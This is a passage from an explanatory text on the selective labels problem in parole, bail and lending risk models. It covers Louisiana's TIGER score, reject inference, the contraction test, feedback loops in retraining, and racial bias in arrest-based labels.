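The models learned only from men the board had released, a limitation known as the selective labels problem. If commissioners had refused parole to other men because of warning signs missing from the data, the models would underestimate those men's risk. Laqueur and Copus checked for this in three ways.

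They began with 3,642 men whom the board refused parole and heard again before the end of 2015. A separate model, trained on the board's decisions, had estimated these men's average chance of parole at the earlier hearing at 20%. At the next hearing, 24% received parole. If the commissioners had seen something damning outside the recorded facts, that rate should have been much lower. Some men may have improved between hearings, which were usually two years apart, but the model's original estimates still predicted well which men would get parole. The test provides little evidence about crime because it only measures whether unrecorded facts affected the board's decisions.

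A more direct check used 6,784 men whom the board had refused parole and who later left prison when their sentences ended. The model accurately predicted how many would be arrested overall but underestimated arrests for violent felonies, predicting 9% when the actual figure was 11.7%. The typical gap between hearing and release was only about nine months, and men who waited longer did not have fewer arrests, which suggests that the men had not become much safer in the meantime.

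The last check used data from 2017, when the release rate rose sharply to 31%. The applicants were much like those of the year before, and the rise may have come from press criticism and the appointment of six new commissioners. The earlier board would therefore probably have kept many of these men in prison. The model predicted that 15% of the men released that year would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the additional releases, about 35% of the total, caused the whole difference, the arrest rate among them was about 2.6/0.35, or 7.4 percentage points, higher than predicted, which is about 50% above the model's estimate. The model's prediction of 3% for violent felony arrests was correct.

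The checks suggest errors of 30% to 50%, so doubling the refused men's risk is a cautious allowance, though it may not be cautious enough for those serving life sentences. The check on completed sentences leaves these men out because they never reach the end of theirs. The 2017 data can include them, but only those the new board was willing to release, and only for a year.

The estimates also depend on arrest being a reasonable stand-in for crime. Laqueur and Copus pay special attention to violent felonies partly because they think biased policing distorts those arrests less than drug arrests. The estimates don't account for punishment as a reason to deny parole, though New York law allows the board to consider it. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the commissioners misjudged risk or knowingly refused to release low-risk people because their crimes were serious. If they already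 knew these people were low-risk, better forecasts would change few decisions.

### Louisiana's TIGER score

In Louisiana, a risk score can prevent someone from getting a parole hearing. A law that took effect on August 1, 2024 allows parole only for prisoners rated low-risk by an instrument approved by the state's corrections secretary. It also requires a unanimous vote and three years without a major disciplinary offense, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024). The state uses TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). The statute, *RS 15:574.2*, doesn't name TIGER, so the secretary could approve a different instrument without a new law.

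A low-risk rating mattered less before 2024. The older wording, shown alongside the changes in the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), required the rating, among other conditions, for parole by majority vote, but a unanimous panel could release someone without it. In 2021, a unanimous panel released Alonzo Allen, who had a moderate score but strong support from his warden. Almost four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

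ProPublica, which investigated the law with the local newsroom Verite News, contrasts Allen with Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair. Alexander had a similar criminal history and the same moderate rating. He had a clean disciplinary record and had taken anger management classes, but two months before his hearing, prison officials told him he was no longer eligible. A parole violation connected to a 1994 drug conviction had counted heavily against him. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the state canceled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some were ineligible for other reasons. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state automatically excludes prisoners this way.

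Keith Nordyke, one of the creators of TIGER, told ProPublica that the score was originally meant to identify the people most likely to reoffend so that they could get counseling, therapy and job training. But *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article from LSU, which helped develop the score, reports that TIGER had also guided release decisions since 2018 and had replaced an older tool that the parole board used. Nordyke used a low score to support a prisoner's successful parole application in 2016. The main change in 2024 was that the rating became a requirement instead of something the board could weigh against other evidence.

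TIGER is an outcome model. Its developers used 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons, and LSU puts its accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the older tool. About 47% of parolees used to return to prison within five years. If accuracy refers to that outcome, predicting that nobody would return would have been right 53% of the time. TIGER would then be a clear improvement, but its predictions would still be wrong for up to one person in five.

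The harm from such a mistake depends on how the state uses the score. If TIGER wrongly rates someone as moderate risk and the prison responds with job training, the person loses some time and the state some money. If the same rating rules out parole, the person may spend years longer in prison. The cutoff between low and moderate risk should therefore differ by purpose. Pennsylvania's board members considered these consequences before the model made its forecasts, whereas Louisiana turned an existing rating into a condition for release.

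A prisoner also can't do much to improve the rating. According to ProPublica, most of TIGER's factors describe the prisoner's past, such as work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, and none measures rehabilitation in prison. This matters less when deciding who should get treatment first, but the score can't show whether the treatment worked. Burgess's table had almost the same weakness. Some of TIGER's factors may also put Black prisoners at a disadvantage, because heavier policing leads to more drug convictions and poorer neighborhoods offer less work. Several legal scholars think the rule may be unconstitutional, since it tightens the conditions for parole after people have received their sentences.

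In a later analysis, ProPublica and Verite News counted 185 parole releases in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office, down from 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from 48% to 26%. At the earlier 48% rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, so roughly three-quarters of the decline came from having fewer hearings.

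TIGER accounts for only part of that decline. The longer required period without disciplinary offenses also excluded people, and the board's director points out that earlier reforms had already released many nonviolent prisoners, leaving fewer good candidates. Measuring the score's effect fairly would require counting the people who met every condition except the low-risk rating.

The low-risk requirement is still in the statute. It applies to people in prison for older crimes, because Louisiana has abolished parole for almost everyone who committed a crime after August 1, 2024. The 2026 legislative session brought no broad change of direction, according to *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a summary by the Parole Project, which helps people leaving prison. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast from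 the Crime and Justice Institute, a research group, that the parole changes will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons.

At Allen's hearing in 2021, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and Allen said it was. A prisoner with the same rating today would not get a hearing to make that argument.

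## Estimating outcomes for people who were refused

Because of selective labels, nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid or how a prisoner denied parole would have behaved outside. Outcomes can be missing for most of the cases on file. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 public records of LendingClub, a US online lender. They contain 53,367 loans with a known outcome, of which 8,644 (16%) defaulted, and 337,277 rejected applications with no outcome. The default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 2% (if every rejected applicant had repaid) to 89% (if none had).

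### What the approved cases can't reveal

In the example of 100 invented applications, 88% of the 65 approved applicants repaid. A model trained on them predicts the same rate for the 35 refused applicants, so about 31 would repay. Suppose the true number is 23, which the lender can't see.

As before, a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $6,000. Lending to all 35 people would lose $49,000, because 12 of them would default. If the model were right, it would earn about $5,000.

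The model goes wrong because of unobservables, facts that the underwriters saw and the training data lack. Splitting the applicants by the one recorded fact shows how:

| Recorded fact | Repaid, among approved | Would have repaid, among refused | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 7 of 8 (88%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| No late payment | 50 of 57 (88%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 67 of 80 (84%) |

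A late payment makes no difference among approved applicants but a large difference among all applicants. In this version of the example, the underwriters were right to hold late payments against people and made exceptions only when something missing from the records, such as the letter about a hospital bill, explained the late payment.

In the notation used earlier, the number the lender wants has two parts:

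E[Y|X] = P(S=1|X) × E[Y|X, S=1] + P(S=0|X) × E[Y|X, S=0]

For applicants with a late payment, that is 0.40 × 0.88 + 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.65. The lender's records supply every number in this calculation except the 0.50. More loans of the same kind would make the 0.88 more precise but would not help estimate the 0.50.

If the underwriters had used only recorded facts, approved and refused applicants with the same facts would repay at the same rate, and the last number would equal the 0.88. Statisticians would then call the refused applicants' unknown outcomes "missing at random". They call them "missing not at random" when unrecorded facts also influenced the decisions. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that a lender is in the first situation if it always follows the same scorecard, and in the second when staff override the score, for example by refusing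 someone because of a court judgment for debt that isn't in the model's data. The lender usually can't tell from its data which situation it is in, because the facts it would need are missing.

Even without unobserved factors, a strict cutoff leaves a gap in the data. If a scorecard refuses everyone with a credit score below 600, the training data contain no borrower with a score of 550. The model can only extend the pattern it found above 600, which may not hold for lower scores.

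### Dropping, failing or reweighting the refused cases

The simplest method is to drop the refused cases and train on the rest. For a probability model such as logistic regression, this can work well if outcomes are missing at random and the approved cases cover the whole range of applicants. If the underwriters used information the model doesn't have, its estimates for refused applicants can be wrong.

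Counting every refused applicant as a default is the opposite extreme, because it assumes that the underwriters never refused anyone who would have repaid. In the example, the estimated repayment rate falls to 35% for applicants with a late payment and 63% for the others. Each figure is the group's approval rate multiplied by the repayment rate among its approved applicants. That repayment rate is 88% in both groups, so the whole difference between the estimates comes from the underwriters' decisions. A model trained on these labels is therefore mostly a decision model, although the lender thinks it predicts outcomes.

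Reweighting makes the approved cases resemble the whole pool. The underwriters approved 8 of the 20 applicants with a late payment, so each of the eight counts 20/8 = 2.5 times. They approved 57 of the 80 without one, so each of those counts 80/57, or about 1.4 times. The weighted repayment rate is (7 × 2.5 + 50 × 1.4) / 100, or 88% again. The mix of recorded facts now matches the pool, but the eight borrowers with late payments also represent the 12 refused applicants, who had no convincing letter. Reweighting also can't account for a kind of applicant the lender never approved.

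### How lenders infer the missing repayments

In the crudest form of reject inference, a model trained on approved applicants scores the refused ones, and the lender labels each as good or bad by whether the score is above a cut-off. The lender then retrains the model on both groups. In the example, all 35 refused applicants score about 0.88, so all are labelled good. Retraining treats these predictions as if they were observed outcomes, so the new model will give similar applicants even higher scores.

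Parceling is meant to account for what the underwriters knew. The lender groups applicants by score and assumes that, within each group, refused applicants default more often than approved ones, perhaps twice as often. Laqueur and Copus did something similar when they doubled the predicted risk of the men New York had refused parole. If the lender doubles the 12% default rate in the example, it expects about 26 of the 35 to repay. The right multiplier is 2.8, but the lender could not work that out from its files.

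| Treatment of the 35 refused applicants | Expected to repay | Implied rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 31 | 88% |
| Count them as defaults | 0 | 57% |
| Reweight the approved cases | 31 | 88% |
| Label them with the model and a cut-off | 35 | 92% |
| Parceling, with defaults doubled | 26 | 83% |
| Invented truth | 23 | 80% |

Other methods try to learn the correction from the data. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes an earlier approach, the economist James Heckman's two-stage model, which estimates approval and default together and allows their unexplained parts to be correlated. If people whom the lender approved despite a poor record default less than expected, the model treats this as evidence that the underwriters had seen something good about them. The usual version for yes-or-no outcomes assumes that the unexplained parts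 follow a bell curve. The model is much more reliable if some recorded fact affects approval but not repayment, but such facts are rare in a lender's files.

A bank in Germany received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. A 2013 analysis used a statistical correction for the missing outcomes of the other 5,780. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), by one of the same researchers, re-examines that analysis and concludes that the data do not identify the bias the correction was meant to remove. Different assumptions about the refused applicants fit the bank's records about equally well, so the estimate depends on which assumption is used.

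A lender can also buy credit bureau data, which may show whether a refused applicant repaid a loan from another lender. This is direct evidence of how that applicant repays, but it concerns a different loan at a different price. Not every lender can get such data, and they leave out people whom every lender refused.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested these methods on much better data, a set of online micro-loans that a lender had approved at random. Their own method labels only some of the rejected applicants, to limit the damage from wrong guesses, and it beat the alternatives. Even so, they conclude that reject inference has only "modest potential" to improve a scorecard. They also found that testing such methods on previously accepted borrowers, as most earlier studies did, gives misleading results.

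They thought correcting how a model is evaluated was more promising than correcting how it is trained. A model usually looks better on approved applicants than it would on all applicants, so a lender that evaluates it only on approved applicants may choose a poor acceptance rate. Their method starts with a prior belief about how likely each rejected applicant was to repay, draws many possible sets of outcomes from it, and averages the model's performance over them. Using this method to choose the acceptance rate raised estimated profit by about 8%. The result still depends on the prior belief, but the belief is written down, so others can challenge it.

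### Five treatments of the same bail cases

The choice among these treatments can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compared five of them on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from January 2016 to June 2020. The models predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, which happened in about 3.8% of cases.

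A refused loan has no repayment outcome, but bail data record whether jailed defendants appeared in court. This record is misleading because the jail brings them there. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because of something like escape or death. Steging and Zbiegień also treated the outcome as unknown when defendants had not paid their bail in full, since most of them stayed in jail too.

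| Treatment of jailed defendants | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label, "appeared" | They would have appeared if released |
| Label them all "failed to appear" | The judge was right to expect that they wouldn't appear |
| Drop them | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Drop them and reweight the rest | Everyone had some chance of release, and the data include everything that influenced it |
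| Copy the label from the 52 most similar released defendants | People with similar records behave alike |

With each treatment, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. Overall, changing the treatment shifted the predictions more than changing the type of model did. The exception was reweighting, which gave almost the same predictions as dropping the jailed defendants, much as it did in the loan example.

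Comparing the models' accuracy doesn't resolve their disagreement. On defendants with a known outcome, all 15 combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is no better than chance. The models are weak, and treatments that disagree about jailed defendants score nearly the same on released ones. Predictions for jailed defendants can't be scored because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

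Keeping the recorded label is the hardest of the five to defend, because it trains the model to treat the people judges worried about most as the most reliable. Labeling all these people as failures repeats the lender's mistake of counting refusals as defaults. Steging and Zbiegień suggest these two approaches could still be useful as the limits of a range. They also raise a legal difficulty with any invented label. A defendant can dispute a wrong conviction on their record, but can't prove what they would have done if a judge had released them.

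### Reporting a range

A builder who can't know the missing outcomes can still estimate a range for them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) assumes a limit on how much the outcome rate can differ between refused and approved people with the same recorded facts, then calculates the highest and lowest risk that the limit allows.

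Suppose the lender in the example assumes that refused applicants repay at the same rate as approved applicants or at a rate up to 30 percentage points lower. Then between 20 and 31 of the 35 refused applicants would repay. The lender does not have to guess an exact figure, and the range includes the true one, 23.

The same calculation can show how wrong the assumption has to be before the decision changes, which is often more useful than knowing which estimate is best. Lending is profitable above a repayment rate of 86%, and approved applicants repay at 88%. Refused applicants are therefore worth lending to only if their repayment rate is less than two percentage points below that of approved applicants with the same facts. No sensible lender would assume this, because its own underwriters reviewed these applicants and refused them.

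Rambachan and colleagues applied their approach to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Different limits substantially changed which applicants counted as low-risk. They also point out that applicants who turn down a bank's terms have private reasons, which even a perfect record of the underwriter's reasoning would not capture.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Some of the missing outcomes can be estimated from similar people who were not refused. A defendant jailed by a strict judge might have been released by a lenient one, and if judges are assigned at random, the lenient judge's cases show what happens when such defendants are released. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduces a test based on this, called contraction.

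Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 75, and 12 miss court. To test a model against the strict judge:

1. Take the 90 people the lenient judge released. Their outcomes are all known.
2. Have the model rank them by risk, and "jail" the riskiest 15 on paper. That leaves 75, as many as the strict judge released.
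3. Count the missed court dates among the 75. If 9 of the 15 had missed court, 18 − 9 = 9 remain.

If the model had jailed the same number of people as the strict judge, there would have been 9 missed court dates instead of 12. This comparison doesn't require guessing how any jailed defendant would have behaved.

The test requires the judges to have similar caseloads. If the lenient judge works the shift when police bring in minor offenders, the comparison is invalid. The test can also evaluate the model only as a way of jailing more people than the lenient judge did, so it can't show what would happen if a court released more. The result also partly reflects the lenient judge's decisions, because that judge had already picked out 10 people to jail, perhaps for good reasons based on information unavailable to any model.

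### The New York bail study

The best-known use of contraction is in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Hima Lakkaraju and colleagues. It covers about 758,000 arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 that led to a pretrial release decision. Judges released a little under three-quarters of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear, so the researchers used that outcome as the label. The model, similar in kind to XGBoost, used the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race.

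Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. The 56% figure doesn't rely on guesses about missing outcomes, because it covers only people who were released. But these figures alone don't show that the judges were wrong, because a better policy would have to jail these people and release others.

Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency, comparing those who worked in the same courthouse at similar times. The second most lenient group jailed about 7 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group and had about 10% fewer missed court dates. If the model had chosen which additional people to jail, the reduction would have been about 20%. The strictest group had about 31% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient group, while the model would have achieved a reduction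 of about 48% at the same jailing rate. Strict judges jailed additional people from across the range of predicted risk, including many whom the model rated as safe, rather than only the next-riskiest defendants.

To estimate the effect of using the model for everyone, the researchers also had to say what jailed defendants would have done. They assumed that jailed defendants would behave like released ones with the same recorded facts:

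| Policy in the simulation | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Jail the same number of people | 24.7% less "crime" |
| Allow the same amount of "crime" | 41.9% fewer people in jail |

"Crime" here means failure to appear in court. Arrests for other crimes, including violent ones, would also have fallen. When the researchers assumed that jailed defendants were much riskier than their records suggested, the gains shrank but did not disappear.

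The contraction results are more convincing than the simulation because they use only outcomes that happened. Reaching the simulation's 41.9% figure would require releasing people whom even lenient judges might have jailed. The simulation also assumes that the model makes the decision, but Steging and Zbiegień cite a large randomized trial in which giving judges a risk score had little effect on whom they detained.

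The study also trained a second model on the judges' own release decisions, using the same recorded facts, which makes it one of the few direct comparisons of the two labels. The model trained on decisions did better than the judges, and the model trained on outcomes did better than both. Goldberg found the same order with psychologists and their patients. The judges did worse than the model of their decisions even though they could also see the defendant and hear the lawyers. This extra information apparently misled them more often than it helped, at least about the risk of missing court. They may also have been pursuing other legitimate aims that neither model measured.

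Later work on New York's judges supports a more limited conclusion. Ashesh Rambachan analyzed 758,027 pretrial decisions and found that at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with the best use of the available information, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The version published in 2024 put the figure at 20%. Both figures are minimums, because other judges may also predict poorly in ways the data can't prove.

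### Lending to some refused applicants at random

A lender can estimate how refused applicants would repay by choosing a group it would normally refuse, lending to a random sample of them and recording what happens. Because the selection is random, it doesn't depend on information missing from the lender's records, such as a letter from a hospital, so that information doesn't bias the estimate. The lender can give more promising applicants a higher chance of selection, as long as it records each person's chance and weights the results accordingly.

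In the example, 66% of refused applicants would repay, so each loan to a randomly chosen one loses $1,400 on average. One hundred such loans would cost the lender about $140,000 and let it estimate the repayment rate to within about nine percentage points. That is expensive for a lender with 35 refusals, but cheap for one about to approve thousands of similar people because a model rated them safe. Smaller loans would reduce the cost, although people may repay a small loan differently from a large one.

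Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran an experiment of this kind with a South African consumer lender and reported it in *Expanding Credit Access* (2010). From 787 applicants whom the lender had narrowly rejected, they randomly selected 325 for a second look, giving stronger applicants better odds. Loan officers then lent to just over half of those selected. The borrowers did better than the control group on a wide range of measures, and there was some evidence that the lender profited from the loans.

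So the lender's cut-off had probably been too strict, but the lender charged about 200% a year. A typical loan lasted four months, with monthly interest of 11.75% of the original amount, so a borrower who repaid in full paid 47% on top of the loan. Ignoring overheads, and assuming that defaulters repay nothing, such a lender breaks even when nearly a third of its borrowers default (0.47/1.47). A mortgage lender could not survive a default rate close to that. The experiment is also a weaker source of training data because officers took a second look at lottery winners and could still refuse them for reasons that nobody recorded. And because the result concerns people just below the cut-off, it is little guide to how those far below it would repay.

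A parole board cannot reasonably release prisoners at random to see who commits a crime, but it could assign cases to panels at random, which would make contraction possible. It could also follow people it refused who later left at the end of their sentences, as the New York parole study did.

### Retraining on a model's own decisions

Estimating these outcomes gets harder once a model makes the decisions. The lender retrains the model every year or so on recent loans, but the model's earlier decisions determined which loans were made. The federal parole board had the same problem with its table of decision labels, because examiners were choosing release dates from the old table. Outcome labels have this problem too, even though they record real events, because the lender sees outcomes only for the loans the model approved.

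*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes several feedback loops. A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score, which makes the next approval easier, but a refused applicant can't raise their score this way. A borrower with a high predicted risk may still get a loan at a higher interest rate, and the higher payments can cause a default. Both loops change the applicants, while the retraining loop, in which decisions determine which outcomes enter the training data, changes only the data. It disappears if outcomes are included regardless of the decision.

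Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove how badly this last loop can go. "Performative" means the predictions affect the people they are about. Researchers had already shown that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that stays the same when retrained on the data it produces. They assumed that the lender sees every outcome.

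In the counterexample, there are 100 applicants, all of whom would repay. A feature x is +1 for 10 of them and −1 for the other 90. The model has a single weight, θ, which can be anything from 0 to some maximum. It estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) and accepts anyone whose estimate is at least 50%.

If the lender could see all 100 outcomes, retraining would set θ to 0, because any higher weight makes the predictions worse for the 90. Everyone would then score exactly 50% and get a loan. But suppose the first model has a small positive weight, so it accepts the 10 and refuses the 90. The 10 all repay, so a higher weight always fits the lender's data better, and retraining pushes θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model now gives the 10 a 95% chance of repaying and the 90 a 5% chance, even though the 90 are good borrowers and the data contains no defaults. Later rounds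 of data won't correct the error, because the lender keeps refusing the 90 and never sees whether they would repay.

A real model would have a constant term and could learn that nearly everyone repays, so the example exaggerates. But the example needs only the fixed cut-off and the missing labels, and doesn't require anybody's behavior to change.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that uses a form of the range described earlier. The model trains on actual outcomes for accepted applicants, and against roughly the worst case within a range of possible repayment rates for refused ones. The range is based on similar people whom any earlier version of the model accepted, and on a limit to how fast the repayment rate can change as applicants' features change. Suppose applicants with a credit score of 650 repay 80% of the time, and the rate can't change by more than 5 percentage points for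 every 10 points of score. Someone with a score of 630 then has between a 70% and a 90% chance of repaying.

They tested this in a simulated lending market based on credit score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The applicants' scores rose or fell in response to the model. The cautious method came closer than any other method to the model that a lender who knew every applicant's outcome would have reached. The average range for refused applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points. Another method, which reused data from earlier rounds, did hardly any better than retraining on accepted applicants alone. A popular correction that combines reweighting with predicted outcomes became very inaccurate, possibly because a fixed cut-off gives some applicants no chance of acceptance.

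Reject inference doesn't reliably break the loop either. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, which found that over repeated retraining, reject inference methods can raise a model's accuracy while its recall collapses. If the model is meant to catch defaults, recall is the share of defaults it catches. A lender that watched only accuracy would then think its model was improving while the model missed more and more defaults.

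The cautious method depends on the limit on how fast repayment can change, and the main simulations assumed the lender knew it. Setting it 50% too high or too low made little difference to the model's losses. But a lender with a fixed cut-off can't learn the limit from accepted applicants alone, because it concerns the applicants who were refused. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from data, they used a small group of applicants accepted at random.

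## Checking that the recorded outcome is the one intended

Even if a parole board knew the outcome for every past applicant, including the people it refused, a model trained on those outcomes could still mislead it. The board wants to know who will commit a crime, but it has records only of whom police arrested. Similarly, a lender wants to know whether a loan is worth making, but its files show whether the borrower fell 90 days behind.

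### Human decisions inside outcome labels

Many outcome labels depend on somebody's decision, even though they are supposed to record events instead of opinions. An arrest requires a police officer to make it. Before someone is returned to prison for breaking parole rules, a parole officer has to notice the violation and report it. A default depends partly on the interest rate the lender charges, and a struggling borrower whose lender grants a payment holiday may never be recorded as late.

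Parole researchers knew about this problem in the 1960s. Glaser and O'Leary, in *Personal Characteristics and Parole Outcome*, a guide for parole board members, collected violation rates from several prison systems, which defined a violation differently:

| Released prisoners | What counted as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, men | Parole revoked, or a new sentence after parole ended, within two years | 36% |
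| New York, men | Declared "delinquent" on parole within one to three years | 37% |
| Minnesota, men | Parole rescinded within one year | 44% |
| Federal, men | Back in prison, convicted of a serious crime or wanted for a violation, after about three years | 35% |
| Washington, men and women | Parole suspended for absconding, breaking rules or being in custody on a felony charge | 38% |

Minnesota's parolees have a worse record after one year than the federal group after three, but the table doesn't show whether they committed more crimes. Glaser and O'Leary warn that a state that paroles few prisoners may release only the lowest-risk ones. Long or close supervision also uncovers more violations, so an agency that supervises vigorously might send more people back to prison even if fewer had committed new crimes. Some recorded failures were preventive measures, such as a warrant for someone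 who had only broken a condition of parole.

Glaser and O'Leary considered it safer to compare parolees within one system, as in their finding that older parolees usually have fewer violations. Even those comparisons are reliable only if officers watch both groups equally closely. If young parolees report every week and older ones every month, some of the difference in recorded violations comes from the supervision.

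### A formula for label bias

For any group of people, the share with a bad outcome on file is:

recorded rate = true rate × chance of detection + false records

The true rate is the share of the group who did the thing in question, such as committing a crime. The chance of detection is the share of those people who end up with a record of it. False records are the share of the whole group who have a record of something they didn't do, for example because of a wrongful arrest.

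If the rates of detection and false records are the same for two groups, the recorded outcome rates may be wrong but still rank the groups correctly. Label bias arises when the gap between recorded and true outcomes differs between groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls measurement bias inevitable, and especially harmful when it skews the labels against a vulnerable group.

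In this invented example, parolees in two districts commit crimes at the same rate, but police catch twice as many of the offenders in one district:

| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Parolees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Committed a crime | 300 | 300 |
| Of those, arrested | 180 (60%) | 90 (30%) |
| Arrested but innocent | 14 | 7 |
| Recorded rate | 19.4% | 9.7% |

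A model that uses district as a feature will rate parolees in the first district as twice as risky as those in the second. If the model has no other features and the board releases people with a predicted risk below 15%, the board will release everyone in the second district and nobody in the first. Collecting more arrest records won't fix this, and testing the model on new cases won't reveal it, because the labels in the test data have the same bias.

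A builder who knew the chance of detection could undo the bias. In the first district, (0.194 − 0.014) / 0.60 gives the true rate, 30%. But detection rates are hard to find, because someone has to count the crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

### How well arrests track crime

Drug arrests are a poor guide to who breaks drug laws. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests, or nearly three times as many arrests per user as for everyone else. The comparison is rough because drug arrests include arrests for selling and surveys of drug use depend on honest answers, but those problems would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

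*Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) reports that in 2018, Black people were 13% of the US population and 36% of those arrested for serious nonfatal violent crimes. Researchers can't tell from these figures alone whether the difference comes from policing or from offending. They also need to know how often a crime leads to an arrest.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as either Black or white. The share of incidents that led to an arrest was:

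| Crime | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for every type of crime, though the gaps for murder and rape were small. Much of the difference came from where people lived. In Memphis, 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, and 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

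Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their data can't test. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or people in heavily Black areas may trust the police less and cooperate less. Either way, a model trained on assault arrests could rate a violent person in Memphis as safer than an equally violent person in Nashville.

Such a model would also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because only about a quarter of the recorded rapes led to an arrest. The true share is probably lower, since the data leave out unreported crimes. The study also treats every arrest as correct, and its 16 states don't represent the whole country.

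These percentages are for single crimes, while a parole label usually records whether a person was arrested at all. If each robbery independently has a 19% chance of leading to an arrest, someone who commits five has about a 65% chance of at least one arrest. At 36% per robbery, the chance is 89%. Unequal detection therefore distorts the label most for people who offend rarely.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrests for violent crime are also biased against Black people. They cite research that finds no higher rate of violent offending among Black people after controlling for factors such as poverty and neighborhood crime. But those controls help explain why people commit crimes, while label bias depends on whether police are equally likely to arrest offenders of different races. The incident data are more relevant to that question, and they suggest the opposite bias for assault and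 robbery.

Their other, stronger objection is that the label behind COMPAS, the commercial risk score, counts any new misdemeanor or felony within two years, although decision-makers are mainly supposed to worry about violence. Predicting only arrests for violent crimes would avoid most of the bias in drug arrests, but it would leave fewer cases to learn from. In the New York parole study, the violence model ranked people less accurately than the model for any arrest.

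### When an informative feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when the label is biased, adding a feature can improve a model's predictions of arrest while worsening its predictions of crime. This is a risk for the many builders who give a model every feature they have, expecting useful ones to help and useless ones to do no harm.

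Imagine two parolees with two past arrests each. One lives where police catch half of all crimes, and the other where they catch a fifth. Two arrests then suggest about four past crimes for the first person and ten for the second. Suppose people tend to move toward the average, so that each will commit a number of crimes halfway between their own past total and an average of six:

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
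|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated past crimes | 4 | 10 |
| Expected future crimes | 5 | 8 |
| Expected future arrests | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives the two people the same risk score. Adding neighborhood as an input makes the model better at predicting arrests, but it then gives the higher score to the person who will probably commit fewer crimes.

The general condition compares people who are alike in the model's other features, X. If a new feature, Z, tends to rise with the label and fall with the true outcome, or the reverse, the builder should leave it out:

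sign of Cov(truth, Z | X) = −sign of Cov(label, Z | X)

Cov is covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Leaving Z out also helps if it has no relationship with the truth once X is known. The result assumes that the model's prediction changes in a straight line with Z and that accuracy is measured by average squared error.

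Even a genuine risk factor can do harm. Suppose that an increase of one unit in Z raises the model's prediction by c, but raises the true outcome by only b. Under the same assumptions, it follows from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' equations that adding Z changes the average squared error in proportion to:

c² − 2cb

When c is positive, the feature helps only if b is more than half of c. For example, if living in a certain neighborhood raises the chance of arrest by 10 percentage points (c) but the chance of committing a crime by only 4 (b), including neighborhood as a feature makes predictions of crime worse.

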